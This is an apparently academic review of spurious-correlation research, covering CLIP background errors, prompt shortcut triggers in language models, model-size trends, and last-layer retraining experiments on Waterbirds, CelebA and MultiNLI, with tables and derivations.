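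Animals in the hard photographs may also be further away or in a different pose, so Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined which part of the image led CLIP to its answer. Their method divides an image into regions with similar content, hides one region at a time, and measures how much the match between the image and the caption weakens. They count a wrong answer as background-driven if the regions that matter most lie mainly outside the animal.

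They applied this to a CLIP model with a B/16 image network on CounterAnimal. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the errors in the easy set and 7.26% in the hard set, or about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones. The increase in background-driven errors therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap between the sets. Many of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

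This method may underestimate the influence of the background. A model that scores two similar species almost equally might rely mostly on the animal and still choose the wrong species because of a small contribution from the background. The method would not count this as an error caused by the background.

Other evidence suggests that the background is only part of the explanation. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models on CounterAnimal with OCCAM, a method that masks out everything except the object. For two of the larger models, the accuracy gap between common and uncommon backgrounds stayed at around 10% and 6% with or without the masking.

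Agarwal and colleagues also built a test, COVAR, by using an image editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 backgrounds. For models pretrained on LAION-2B, accuracy on these images rose from 59.7% with the L network to 60.2% with H and 61.6% with bigG. Of the errors these models made, 16.9%, 16.4% and 17.8% respectively were background-driven. Multiplying these shares by the error rates gives about 7% of all images for each model, so the larger models made fewer errors overall but about as many background-driven ones.

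*From What to How* (2025) reports a more favourable trend on a different task. Larger CLIP models were consistently better at separating images of a class from distractors with a spurious resemblance to it. They were also better at separating the class from unrelated classes, so the improvement may reflect better recognition in general.

Newer models that answer questions about images also make mistakes of this kind. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 types of spurious correlation from errors made by GPT-4o and tested 15 models on them, the best of which reached 37.1% accuracy. Because the benchmark consists of cases that had misled a strong model, this figure doesn't measure how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use.

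### Language models with a shortcut in the prompt

Researchers can control a spurious correlation exactly by putting it in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) used tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The prompt contained four reviews with their correct labels. They added a meaningless trigger, either a single word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to every example with one chosen label. They then added the same trigger to new reviews with the opposite label. A model that associates the trigger with the chosen label will get these reviews wrong.

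The trigger did not simply make the text harder to understand. In control runs, adding it only to the examples in the prompt usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and adding it only to the new reviews changed accuracy by less than four. The large drops occurred when the trigger appeared in both.

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use the shortcut. They tested two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, another family of language models.

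| OPT model | Accuracy without trigger | With trigger word | With trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 84.1% | 75.3% (−8.8) | 54.5% (−29.6) |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 77.3% (−5.4) | 51.9% (−30.9) |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 77.4% (−9.4) | 57.3% (−29.5) |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 71.1% (−18.9) | 57.1% (−32.9) |

*Averages over three sentiment datasets and one of offensive language, calculated from the results of Tang and colleagues. Drops are in percentage points.*

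With the trigger word, the largest model's accuracy fell by far the most and ended lowest. The three smaller models showed no steady trend. With the trigger sentence, accuracy fell by about the same amount at every size, and the largest model was still slightly more accurate than the smallest.

The difference between model sizes is larger in the GPT-2 results, where the average drop with the trigger word was 1.0 points for the smaller model and 33.7 for the larger. But the smaller model scored only 50% to 52% without any trigger, which is about chance. It had not learned the task from the prompt, so its small drop is not evidence of robustness.

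Tang and colleagues report the same trend for tasks in which the model must extract a name or date from a sentence, but their OPT results show the opposite. In all four combinations of dataset and trigger, the drop was smaller at 13 billion parameters than at 1.3 billion, and in one it fell from 15.6 to 6.6 points. The evidence that the drop generally increases with model size is therefore weak.

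Unlike Waterbirds, the prompts also contain no counterexamples, so a model has no evidence that the trigger is irrelevant. A larger model might follow the trigger more often simply because it is better at picking up patterns from examples. In prompts with eight examples, including the trigger in one example caused a larger drop than including it in four. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), which tested language models on several kinds of shortcut, likewise found that examples in the prompt were not enough to prevent shortcut use. It suggests that asking models to reason step by step may help.

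A 2023 collection of tasks by McKenzie and colleagues includes a similar case, hindsight neglect, in which all the examples are correct but misleading. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the model must use a bet's expected value to judge whether the bet was worth taking. In the examples, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, so the outcome alone gives the right answer. Models trained with less compute generally scored about 50%, and scores fell below chance at around 10²² training operations.

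That decline, measured in models of up to 13 billion parameters, may not continue at much larger sizes. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) describes later work that tested a wider range of models and found that many curves in the collection were U-shaped, with accuracy recovering in the largest models. Worked examples or step-by-step reasoning also prevented some of the failures.

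### Differences between models of one family

Saxena and colleagues tested 19 image-text models from four families, with up to 241 billion parameters. They note that even models in the same family may differ in their image network, training data and alignment procedure as well as in size.

In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, a smaller model beat a larger one from the same family on a question category by a net margin of at least five questions. Some differences were large. On puzzles that require fitting pieces of an image together, the 4-billion-parameter version of Molmo 2 scored 79.3% and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 58.7%. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since only 133 of the 375 were statistically significant even before correcting for the number of comparisons.

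The benchmarks were ordinary ones with no planted spurious feature. A drop in accuracy from a smaller model to a larger one, such as the 24-point drop on UrbanCars, therefore does not by itself show that the larger model relies more on spurious features.

Failures are also difficult to trace to a correlation in the pretraining data when that data is not public. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) studied language models that associate certain sentence structures with certain topics. GPT-4o and Llama 4 were less accurate when the usual pairing changed, but the paper calls these results speculative because it could not confirm that either model had trained on the dataset containing the correlation.

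## Probing experiments: how well the core feature can be read from the representation

Retraining the last layer can help show whether a model fails like the invented model A, whose last layer misuses a good representation, or like model B, whose representation is weaker. Worst-group accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases. If it rises sharply with a new last layer, the representation already contained the necessary information.

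### How last-layer retraining works

The standard version is Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). Kirichenko and colleagues proposed it as a way to repair biased classifiers, and Izmailov and colleagues later used it to measure feature quality. It requires a network already trained on the biased data and a held-out set with group labels, usually the validation set. The steps are:

1. Freeze the network and discard its last layer.
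2. Run each held-out example through the network and record its representation *z*.
3. Subsample the larger groups at random to match the smallest. Rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from *z*.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random subsets, and average the ten sets of weights.
6. Use the averaged weights as the new last layer, and report worst-group accuracy on the test set.

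For two classes, with *y* equal to +1 or −1, the regression in step 4 minimizes

$$\sum_{i}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(v\cdot z_i+b)}\big)+\lambda\lVert v\rVert_1 .$$

The second term is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero. Its strength λ is the only setting that needs tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the regression on half of the held-out data with each of seven strengths, choose the strength with the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half, and refit on all the held-out data.

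The Waterbirds validation set contains 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on each background. A balanced subset therefore has 532 images. All ten subsets include the same 266 waterbirds, so only the landbirds differ between them.

In a balanced subset, the background does not predict the label, so the regression gains little from putting weight on it. Izmailov and colleagues also run the procedure with the background as the label, which measures how well the spurious feature can be decoded.

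### Robust training mostly changes the last layer

Izmailov and colleagues tested whether methods such as group DRO, which can greatly improve worst-group accuracy, do so by producing better features, as researchers have often assumed. They compared pretrained networks before and after retraining the last layer. On Waterbirds, retraining raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with ERM from 68.8% to 91.1%. With group DRO and early stopping, accuracy was 90.6% before retraining and 90% after, so retraining eliminated group DRO's advantage of almost 22 points.

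| Training method | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.0% → 89.4% | 67.5% → 72.6% | 61.0% → 78.8% |
| equal sampling of groups | 49.1% → 85.4% | 62.0% → 71.6% | 73.5% → 79.3% |
| equal sampling of groups, stopped early | 83.7% → 89.8% | – | 74.7% → 77.0% |
| group DRO, stopped early | 90.6% → 91.1% | 73.5% → 73.3% | 80.4% → 77.3% |

*Worst-group accuracy before and after last-layer retraining, from Izmailov and colleagues.*

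After retraining, no method beat ERM by more than about two points on any dataset. Differences this small are hard to interpret on CelebA, where the standard error for blond men is over two points at this level of accuracy.

The CelebA results for equal sampling are the most relevant to the widening experiments. This method draws examples from each group equally often, so it has the same aim as the reweighting that Sagawa and colleagues used in 2020. The network sees each blond man an average of about 29 times per pass. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 83.7% with early stopping to 49.1% after all 20 passes. With last-layer retraining, it fell much less, from 89.8% to 85.4%. Most of the damage from long training was therefore in the last layer, though the smaller drop after retraining suggests that the features also got slightly worse.

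Under ERM, training for longer had even less effect on the features. Worst-group accuracy after retraining came close to its final level within five passes on every dataset and then stayed roughly constant, even when the original classifier's accuracy declined. Group DRO on Waterbirds was an exception, as its features deteriorated with more training, though less than its worst-group accuracy before retraining did.

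Retraining helps much less on MultiNLI than on the image datasets. ERM gained only five points, and even the best method stayed below 74%. Most of the remaining errors probably come from a representation that doesn't separate the three classes well enough, as in the invented model B.

### Weight decay can move the two measures in opposite directions

Izmailov and colleagues also varied weight decay, the penalty on large weights, when they trained a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM. On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest after retraining. Choosing a network by its worst-group accuracy before retraining would therefore have ruled out the one with the best features.

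Their experiments with BERT on MultiNLI show a similar but smaller effect. Raising weight decay from 0 to 1 lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.1% to 63.2% before retraining but raised it from 73.8% to 74.6% afterwards. Raising weight decay to 10 lowered both, to 23.4% before retraining and 39.9% after.

A difference of less than a point could be due to chance, but changes in training settings can affect the last layer far more than the features. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.001 to 0.01 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 24.1%. After last-layer retraining, the two networks reached 92.9% and 88.0%.

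So when a strong penalty helps large reweighted models on minority groups, as found earlier, it might do so mainly by changing how the last layer weights its features. This must be the explanation in the random-feature experiments on Waterbirds, because the image network was frozen.

### How much of the measured quality comes from pretraining

High decodability on Waterbirds doesn't show that a network learned its bird features from that dataset. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to the balanced validation images. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. It rose only to 92.9% when they fine-tuned the network on the Waterbirds training set before fitting the last layer.

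Fine-tuning made almost no difference for ConvNeXt Large, a much larger image network. The version pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger dataset whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species, scored 94% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining.

The reported figure for a ConvNeXt Large fine-tuned on Waterbirds is 97.2%, but that network had a second stage of pretraining on the standard ImageNet. The three-point difference from 94.3% therefore reflects a change in pretraining.

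Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test on a ResNet-50 with and without each stage of training:

| ImageNet pretraining | Training on the biased dataset | Waterbirds, before → after retraining | CelebA, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| no | yes | 6.9% → 53.9% | 39.8% → 85.0% |
| yes | no | 88.7% after | 73.1% after |

*Worst-group accuracy in the experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues.*

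On Waterbirds, the network trained from random weights reached only 53.9% accuracy after last-layer retraining. This is barely better than guessing between two classes, so its representation contained little usable information about the birds. Waterbirds has few training images. CelebA has over 30 times as many, and there the network trained from random weights came within about three points of the pretrained one after retraining. Its worst-group accuracy before retraining was below 40%, so most of its failure on blond men came from the last layer.

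Izmailov and colleagues found the same contrast. Their randomly initialized ResNet-50 was not competitive with pretrained networks on Waterbirds or on FMOW, a dataset of satellite images labeled by type of building or land use and grouped by region of the world. On CelebA, it was also worse, but by much less.

A BERT model trained from random weights on MultiNLI reached 45.4% after retraining, compared with 73.8% for the pretrained version. A new last layer on the same model detected whether the second sentence contained a negation word with a worst-group accuracy of 94.9%, against 83.6% with pretraining. Without pretraining, the network encoded the spurious feature very well but the core feature, the relation between the sentences, poorly. The weak encoding of the core feature may partly explain why Pham and colleagues found no improvement with size when they trained BERT on MultiNLI from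 random weights.

### Retraining across model sizes

In Izmailov and colleagues' comparison of many fine-tuned networks, worst-group accuracy after retraining generally rose roughly linearly with average accuracy on data like the training set. These networks differ in architecture and pretraining as well as size. A smaller experiment on MultiNLI compares two sizes each of BERT and DeBERTa, a later language model with a modified version of BERT's architecture:

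| Model | Retrained last layer, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, original last layer | Fine-tuned, retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 37.4% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| BERT-Large | 34.4% | 70.6% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 58.5% | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 81.2% | 84.8% |

*Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, from Izmailov and colleagues.*

After fine-tuning and retraining, the larger BERT was 2.8 points better than the smaller one and the larger DeBERTa was 2.5 points better, so the core feature was somewhat easier to decode from the larger models. The larger models' original last layers were not consistently better at using it, since retraining added less for the larger BERT than for the smaller one (6.0 points against 7.7) but more for the larger DeBERTa (3.6 against 1.9). Izmailov and colleagues do not report variation between runs for this comparison, so differences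 of a point or two are uncertain.

Much of the larger BERT's advantage must have developed during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, both sizes scored close to the 33% expected from guessing among three classes, and the larger one was slightly worse. On Waterbirds, however, LaBonte and colleagues found that larger ResNets already did better with the pretrained network frozen. A larger model can therefore start with better features for the task or learn better ones from the biased data, depending on the dataset.

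These results concern pretrained models. Testing the 2020 CelebA networks in the same way would mean retraining the last layer at each width from 1 to 96. Neither Izmailov and colleagues nor Kirichenko and colleagues did this. The ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on CelebA from random weights comes closest, but it was much deeper and was trained with ERM and random cropping. Its results show that a large network can encode hair colour well and still fail on blond men, but not whether the encoding improves or declines with width.

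Such a test would also be hard to interpret. A wider network passes more features to its last layer, which gives the logistic regression more information but also makes it easier to overfit a small balanced sample. To separate these effects, researchers could reduce the representations to the same number of features at every width, or check whether the results change with a larger balanced sample.

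### Memorized examples mislead a new last layer

*Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation: friend or foe?* (Menon, Rawat and Kumar, 2020) retrained the last layer on balanced training data, an approach that needs no held-out examples. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, it tried to correct errors on minority groups by retraining the classifier and adjusting its decision threshold on part of the training data. Izmailov and colleagues cite it among earlier evidence that ERM can learn good core features despite a spurious correlation.

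Kirichenko and colleagues compared three choices of data:

| Data for the new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| held-out examples | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| training examples | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| training examples, with minority groups left out when training the feature extractor | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

*Worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer. CivilComments uses 16 overlapping groups here, so its figures are not comparable with those of Izmailov and colleagues.*

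The last two rows both use balanced samples of the training set to train the new last layer, but differ in whether the feature extractor had already trained on the minority examples. On CelebA, leaving all the blond men out of the extractor's training raised worst-group accuracy by more than eight points.

Kirichenko and colleagues explain this by a mismatch between training and test representations. Once the extractor has trained on an image, the image's representation may no longer resemble that of a new image from the same group. They plotted the Waterbirds features along their two main directions of variation and found that the minority groups had clearly shifted between training and test, but not when the extractor had not seen the minority images. A last layer fitted to the training representations therefore learns to classify memorized representations of blond men, which helps less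 with new images of blond men.

This complicates the idea that the problem lies only in the last layer. The extractor can encode new minority images well enough for a classifier fit on held-out data to recover their labels, yet still memorize the minority images it trained on. Reweighting those training images in the last layer can't fully correct for this because their representations don't match those of new minority images. Large networks may fail under reweighting partly for this reason, although Kirichenko and colleagues did not test whether the mismatch grows with width.

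### Why a biased network can still encode the core feature

The core feature can remain decodable even when a network's predictions seem not to depend on it. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with ColorMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. They trained a small network from random weights to assign each digit to one of five pairs (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on). In most of the training images, each pair had its own colour.

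| Training digits in their pair's usual colour | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original last layer | 85.1% | 66.0% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Retrained last layer | 93.8% | 92.6% | 91.6% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

*Worst-group accuracy on ColorMNIST, from Kirichenko and colleagues. With no correlation in training, the original network reached 94.5%.*

As the correlation strengthened from 80% to 95%, worst-group accuracy fell by 44 points when measured before retraining, but by only about 2 points when measured afterwards. Greater reliance on colour hardly affected how well the network encoded the digit's shape until almost no counterexamples were left.

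Qiu and colleagues offer an explanation based on their experiments with strings of +1s and −1s. Most hidden neurons in their two-layer networks specialized, developing large weights on the inputs that make up either the spurious feature or the core feature. Retraining the last layer then reduced the weight on the spurious neurons relative to the core neurons.

Neurons in image networks are harder to match to features, so Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one. Very few neurons had large weights in both cases, which suggests that these networks also represent the two features in largely separate neurons.

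They also analysed why ordinary training leaves weight on the spurious neurons after a network has learned the core feature. Suppose the core part of the network outputs +γ_c or −γ_c, the spurious part outputs +γ_s or −γ_s, and the two features agree in a fraction λ of the data. With φ as the sigmoid function, the average loss is

$$L=-\lambda\log\phi(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)-(1-\lambda)\log\phi(\gamma_c-\gamma_s).$$

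If the features agree 90% of the time and the core part has learned nothing, the loss is lowest at γ_s = ln 9, or about 2.2. As γ_c grows, the best γ_s falls, but only to about half that value. On balanced data, λ is 0.5 and the best γ_s is zero for any γ_c, so using the spurious feature no longer lowers the loss, even if the network's core features have not changed.

Neurons that have learned the spurious feature take up part of the network's capacity, so Qiu and colleagues suggest that a small network may never learn the core feature. If so, extra width would make the core feature easier to decode, even if it also made memorization easier. Qiu and colleagues based this suggestion on a theoretical result about spurious neurons and did not compare widths in their main experiments.

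### When training on biased data damages the core feature

The experiments on Waterbirds, CelebA and ColorMNIST all have core features that predict the label almost perfectly. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, argue that last-layer retraining works much less well if the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. In their model, the core input *x*₁ determines the label up to some noise, and the spurious input *x*₂ depends on the label during training:

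$$y=x_1\beta+\epsilon_{\mathrm{core}},\qquad x_2=y\gamma^{\top}+\epsilon_{\mathrm{spu}}.$$

The noise terms have variances η²_core and η²_spu (per entry of *x*₂). At test time, *x*₂ contains only noise. The predictor with the lowest training loss combines the two features, giving the core feature a weight of

$$\alpha=\frac{\eta^2_{\mathrm{spu}}}{\eta^2_{\mathrm{core}}+\eta^2_{\mathrm{spu}}}$$

and the spurious feature the remaining 1 − α.

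The problem arises when a network stores this combination as a single feature. A new last layer can rescale the feature but can't separate its two parts. To restore the core signal to full strength, it has to divide by α, so the spurious noise enters the prediction with a weight of (1 − α)/α, which equals η²_core/η²_spu. This weight is only 0.11 if the core noise variance is a ninth of the spurious noise variance. If the core noise variance is instead four times the spurious noise variance, the weight is 4, and the best compromise is to recover only part of the core signal.

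Ye and colleagues prove a general version for a two-layer linear network with unlimited training data. If the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the test loss after retraining approaches at most 1 + η²_core/η²_spu times the lowest possible loss. If the core noise is larger, they prove a lower bound on the loss that can be much larger than the optimum. The network cannot memorize unlimited data, so these results show that features can go wrong without memorization.

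They tested the prediction on Waterbirds by mislabeling some images while keeping the background in agreement with the label 95% of the time. They compared a ResNet-50 before and after fine-tuning, retraining the last layer in both cases. Fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy by 1.81 points with no added label noise, but lowered it by 5.5 points when 10% of the labels were flipped. It was already harmful at 6% label noise, just above the 5% of images whose background disagreed with the label.

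The labels for the new last layer were noisy too, but this can't explain the decline. Features that Ye and colleagues selected from the pretrained network without using any labels scored 93.2% with clean labels and 93.1% with 10% of them flipped. The fine-tuned features fell from 95.0% to 87.6%. (These figures are not comparable with other Waterbirds results, because Ye and colleagues defined groups by background alone.)

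Results on other datasets depended on the gap between the two noise levels. On images that combine a photograph (the core feature) with a handwritten digit (the spurious feature), the effect of fine-tuning ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12. On a modified version of CelebA, the gain from fine-tuning shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 with 10% label noise.

Ye and colleagues freeze some of the pretrained features and train the rest on the biased data. The new last layer can then use information that training would otherwise have mixed with the background or removed. With a quarter of the features frozen, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.4% at 10% label noise, nearly five points higher than with ERM.

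If some neurons specialized in the core feature and others in the spurious one, a network would be easier to repair than this theory implies, because the last layer could reduce the weight on the spurious feature alone. These studies leave open whether a wider network separates the two features more. Ye and colleagues assume a representation with far fewer features than inputs and do not vary its width.

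### How far to trust the retrained accuracy

Last-layer retraining can underestimate how well the core feature can be decoded. On CivilComments, retraining reduced the worst-group accuracy of the group DRO network from 80.4% to 77.3%. The original last layer was also a linear classifier on the same features, so retraining failed to find the best linear classifier. The procedure also misses information that only a nonlinear classifier could extract.

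Small balanced samples are one source of error. On Waterbirds, the regression has 532 images and, for a ResNet-50, 2,048 features. With more features than examples, the new last layer can overfit, just like the large models it is used to examine. The L1 penalty reduces this risk. Without it, Kirichenko and colleagues obtained 87.7% instead of 92.9% on Waterbirds, and 86.0% instead of 88.3% on CelebA. Averaging several regressions also helps. On CelebA, a single regression reached 85%, while the average of three reached 88.6%.

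These differences are as large as many of the differences between networks, so when two studies use different penalties or held-out sets, a gap of a few points in retrained accuracy may not reflect a difference in the features. The method also needs group labels, which many real datasets lack, and some datasets have no examples from one of the groups. Izmailov and colleagues could not build a balanced sample from a chest X-ray dataset because it had no known images of healthy patients with a chest drain.

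A high score may be weak evidence of what the network learned from the biased data, even without ImageNet pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, then fitted a new last layer for other tasks. It could distinguish 7s from 9s with 92.5% accuracy and coats from dresses with 92.1%, but cars from trucks with only 61.4%. Simple core features can therefore be decodable from a network whose training task did not require them. The retrained score shows that training on the biased data improved the representation only if it exceeds a baseline of this kind. It did in their experiments when the spurious correlation was 95% or 99%.

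Retraining also doesn't guarantee that the new classifier ignores the spurious feature. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with randomly swapped backgrounds. On test images of the same kind, the share of predictions that matched the background's class fell from 14.8% to 11.2%. Some of these matches may be chance errors, but others probably come from features that respond to both the object and its surroundings.

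## Comparing the designs: which differences explain the opposite trends

The widening and fine-tuning experiments differ in their training objective, their starting weights and the part of the model that grows. No single pair of results can show which difference matters, but the control runs and repetitions rule out some possibilities.

| Study | Starting weights | What grows | Objective | Zero training error? | Measure | Trend with size |
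|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, CelebA | random | width of a ResNet-10 | group reweighting | wide models | worst-group error | worse |
| Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds | pretrained and frozen ResNet-18 | number of random features | group reweighting | large models | worst-group error | worse beyond 90 features |
| Sagawa and colleagues, control runs | as in the two rows above | as above | ERM | large models | worst-group error | poor at every size |
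| Pham and colleagues, repetition of both series | as above | as above | ERM | trained to convergence | worst-group error | better at first, then level |
| Pham and colleagues, fine-tuning | pretrained | depth or width of the whole network | ERM | at or near zero | worst-group error | better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, level on CelebA |
| Pham and colleagues, from scratch | random | depth or width of the whole network | ERM | at or near zero | worst-group error | level |
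| LaBonte and colleagues, fine-tuning | pretrained | depth and width together | ERM with class-balancing | larger models, except on MultiNLI | worst-group accuracy | mostly better if the balancing method suits the dataset |
| LaBonte and colleagues, last layer only, Waterbirds | pretrained and frozen | the frozen ResNet | ERM with class-balancing | – | worst-group accuracy | better |
| Izmailov and colleagues, MultiNLI | pretrained | BERT and DeBERTa, from base to large | ERM, then a retrained last layer | – | worst-group accuracy after retraining | slightly better |

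Error rose when Sagawa and colleagues enlarged reweighted models, but it fell on some datasets when the other teams enlarged pretrained networks. The two trends may have different causes.

### The training objective

Pham and colleagues repeated the 2020 designs but trained with ERM, which makes their study the closest thing to a controlled test of the training objective. If width alone were harmful, worst-group error should have risen again, but it did not. On Waterbirds, the error settled near that of the 2020 ERM control runs, far above that of the best of the smaller reweighted models.

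The same was true of the hair colour task on CelebA. Pham and colleagues also widened the ResNet-10 on the lipstick task, which the 2020 study did not include. Worst-group error on that task approached 30% and did not rise with width.

In their introduction, Pham and colleagues note that the earlier harm appeared under reweighting and call their own findings "complementary".

The ERM models in the 2020 control runs may have had little room to get worse, since even the small ones failed on the worst group. This explanation is less convincing for the lipstick task and the larger fine-tuned networks on Waterbirds, where worst-group performance was better and larger size still showed no harm.

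Theory only partly supports the idea that increasing model size is harmless under ERM. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analysed random-feature regression on a majority and a minority group whose inputs have the same distribution but whose labels follow different linear rules. In the limit of large models and datasets, they split the minority group's error into the part due to noise in the training labels and the part that remains without it. Beyond the interpolation threshold, neither part grew as they added features, even when the two rules were exact opposites.

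Maity and colleagues first analysed ordinary linear regression and found that overparameterization increased minority error when the labels had little noise. They considered that model inadequate because it did not reproduce the results of Pham and colleagues, so the agreement between their random-feature model and those results is weak as independent evidence.

Results also differed in a classification version of the model, where majority error always fell with size, but minority error fell only when the angle between β₀ and β₁ was acute, and rose when it was obtuse. We can translate the angle into terms of core and spurious features, although Maity and colleagues don't divide the input this way. Suppose the best rule for the majority puts weight *c* on the core feature and *s* on the spurious one, and the best rule for the minority uses *c* and −*s*. The angle is obtuse exactly when *s*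 is larger than *c*, so size hurts the minority when the spurious feature has more weight than the core one. ERM may therefore not always prevent size from hurting the minority.

Bombari and Mondelli likewise describe the effect of overparameterization under ERM as less well understood than its effect under reweighting. They trained an overparameterized two-layer network with ERM on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks. With almost no penalty on large weights, the network's output still depended on the spurious part of the input, whereas the output of their linear regression no longer did. They varied the penalty and not the width, so the experiment shows that a large ERM model can rely on a spurious feature, but not that it does so more than a smaller network would.

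The fine-tuning results of LaBonte and colleagues may include an exception. The paper describes the flat or falling trends for unbalanced classes together with those for unsuitable balancing methods, so it is unclear how much of the fall occurred with plain ERM.

The training objective explains the rise in error in the 2020 experiments well. It can't explain the improvement in larger pretrained networks, because Pham and colleagues used ERM both for those networks and for the randomly initialized ones that did not improve.

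### Pretraining

Pretraining is neither sufficient nor necessary to keep models from doing worse as they grow. The 2020 Waterbirds models all took their input from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, yet their worst-group error rose with size. The networks of Pham and colleagues were randomly initialized and did no worse as they grew.

| | ERM | Group reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained features | level or better | worse (Waterbirds) |
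| Random starting weights | level | worse (CelebA) |

*Effect of a larger model on the worst group in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues and of Pham and colleagues.*

In this table, whether increasing model size worsens results depends on the training objective. Pretraining makes a difference only under ERM, where it sometimes makes results improve with size instead of staying flat.

However, the table combines two very different kinds of pretrained model. None of these studies fine-tuned whole pretrained networks of several sizes with group reweighting, which would be the most direct test. The nearest evidence comes from Izmailov and colleagues, who sampled the groups equally, and LaBonte and colleagues, who upsampled or upweighted the smaller class. In both studies, worst-group accuracy fell during long training runs. These results suggest that fine-tuning a large pretrained network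 with reweighting could also fail, though they don't show how the failure depends on size.

Pretraining matters more when the pretrained network itself grows. In two experiments on Waterbirds, researchers fitted a linear classifier to the features of a frozen network. Sagawa and colleagues kept the same ResNet-18 and computed more random features from its output, and error rose. All 10,000 features come from the same 512 numbers, so they add no information about the bird, only more ways to separate the training images. LaBonte and colleagues replaced the ResNet with a larger one, which can add information about the bird, and error fell.

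The comparison is confounded because one team reweighted the groups and the other balanced the classes, and because the larger ResNets also produce more features. Still, it suggests that "model size" in this literature can mean either the classifier's capacity to fit exceptions or the quality of the features it receives.

### A cleaner core feature

By the memorization argument of Sagawa and colleagues, scale should help if larger pretrained networks encode the core feature with less noise, because a classifier that uses the core feature would then have fewer exceptions to memorize. This is a hypothesis, because none of the studies measured the noise across network sizes and compared it with the trend in worst-group error.

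The linear model from the theory section shows how large the effect could be. The table below extends the earlier calculation to more values of the core noise, with the same assumptions of a 95% majority share and a noiseless spurious feature.

| Core noise | Small classifier, reweighted | Small classifier, ERM | Wide classifier, either objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ_core = 1 | 16% | 68% | 79% |
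| σ_core = 0.8 | 11% | 47% | 51% |
| σ_core = 0.6 | 5% | 22% | 22% |
| σ_core = 0.5 | 2% | 10% | 10% |

*Calculated error on new minority examples.*

Widening a reweighted classifier without changing its features corresponds to moving from the first column of errors to the last, which raises minority error from 16% to 79% in the top row. Giving a wide classifier better features corresponds to moving down the last column, which lowers the error from 79% to 10%, even though the classifier still memorizes every exception. The same model can therefore produce both trends. It also predicts that widening an ERM classifier does little harm at any noise level, so the trend under ERM could be flat even if small models had not already failed.

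Some of the probing results fit this account. With a last layer fitted to balanced data and no training on Waterbirds, a frozen ResNet-50 reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% and the much larger ConvNeXt Large reached 94%. If we treat the remaining errors as noise in the core feature, the calculation gives a wide classifier a minority error of more than half for the ResNet-50 and under a third for the ConvNeXt. But the ConvNeXt was also pretrained on a larger dataset, so its size may not explain its better features.

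We can also compare the calculation with a network trained on the biased images. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 of Kirichenko and colleagues reached 92.9% on Waterbirds after last-layer retraining. From that figure, the calculation predicts a minority error of about 34% before retraining, while the actual worst-group error was 25%. The prediction is too high, but reasonably close for a calculation that ignores class imbalance and treats the features as fixed.

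LaBonte and colleagues make the related suggestion that Waterbirds and CelebA have a favourable spurious-core information ratio. But Sagawa and colleagues found that increasing model size was harmful on the same two datasets. The suggestion can therefore explain the opposite trends only if the ratio depends on the network that extracts the features as well as on the photographs.

The simulation that introduced this ratio gives only indirect support, because Sagawa and colleagues varied only the noise in the spurious feature and did not make the core feature cleaner. A larger pretrained network might also encode the background more clearly, which would offset part of the benefit.

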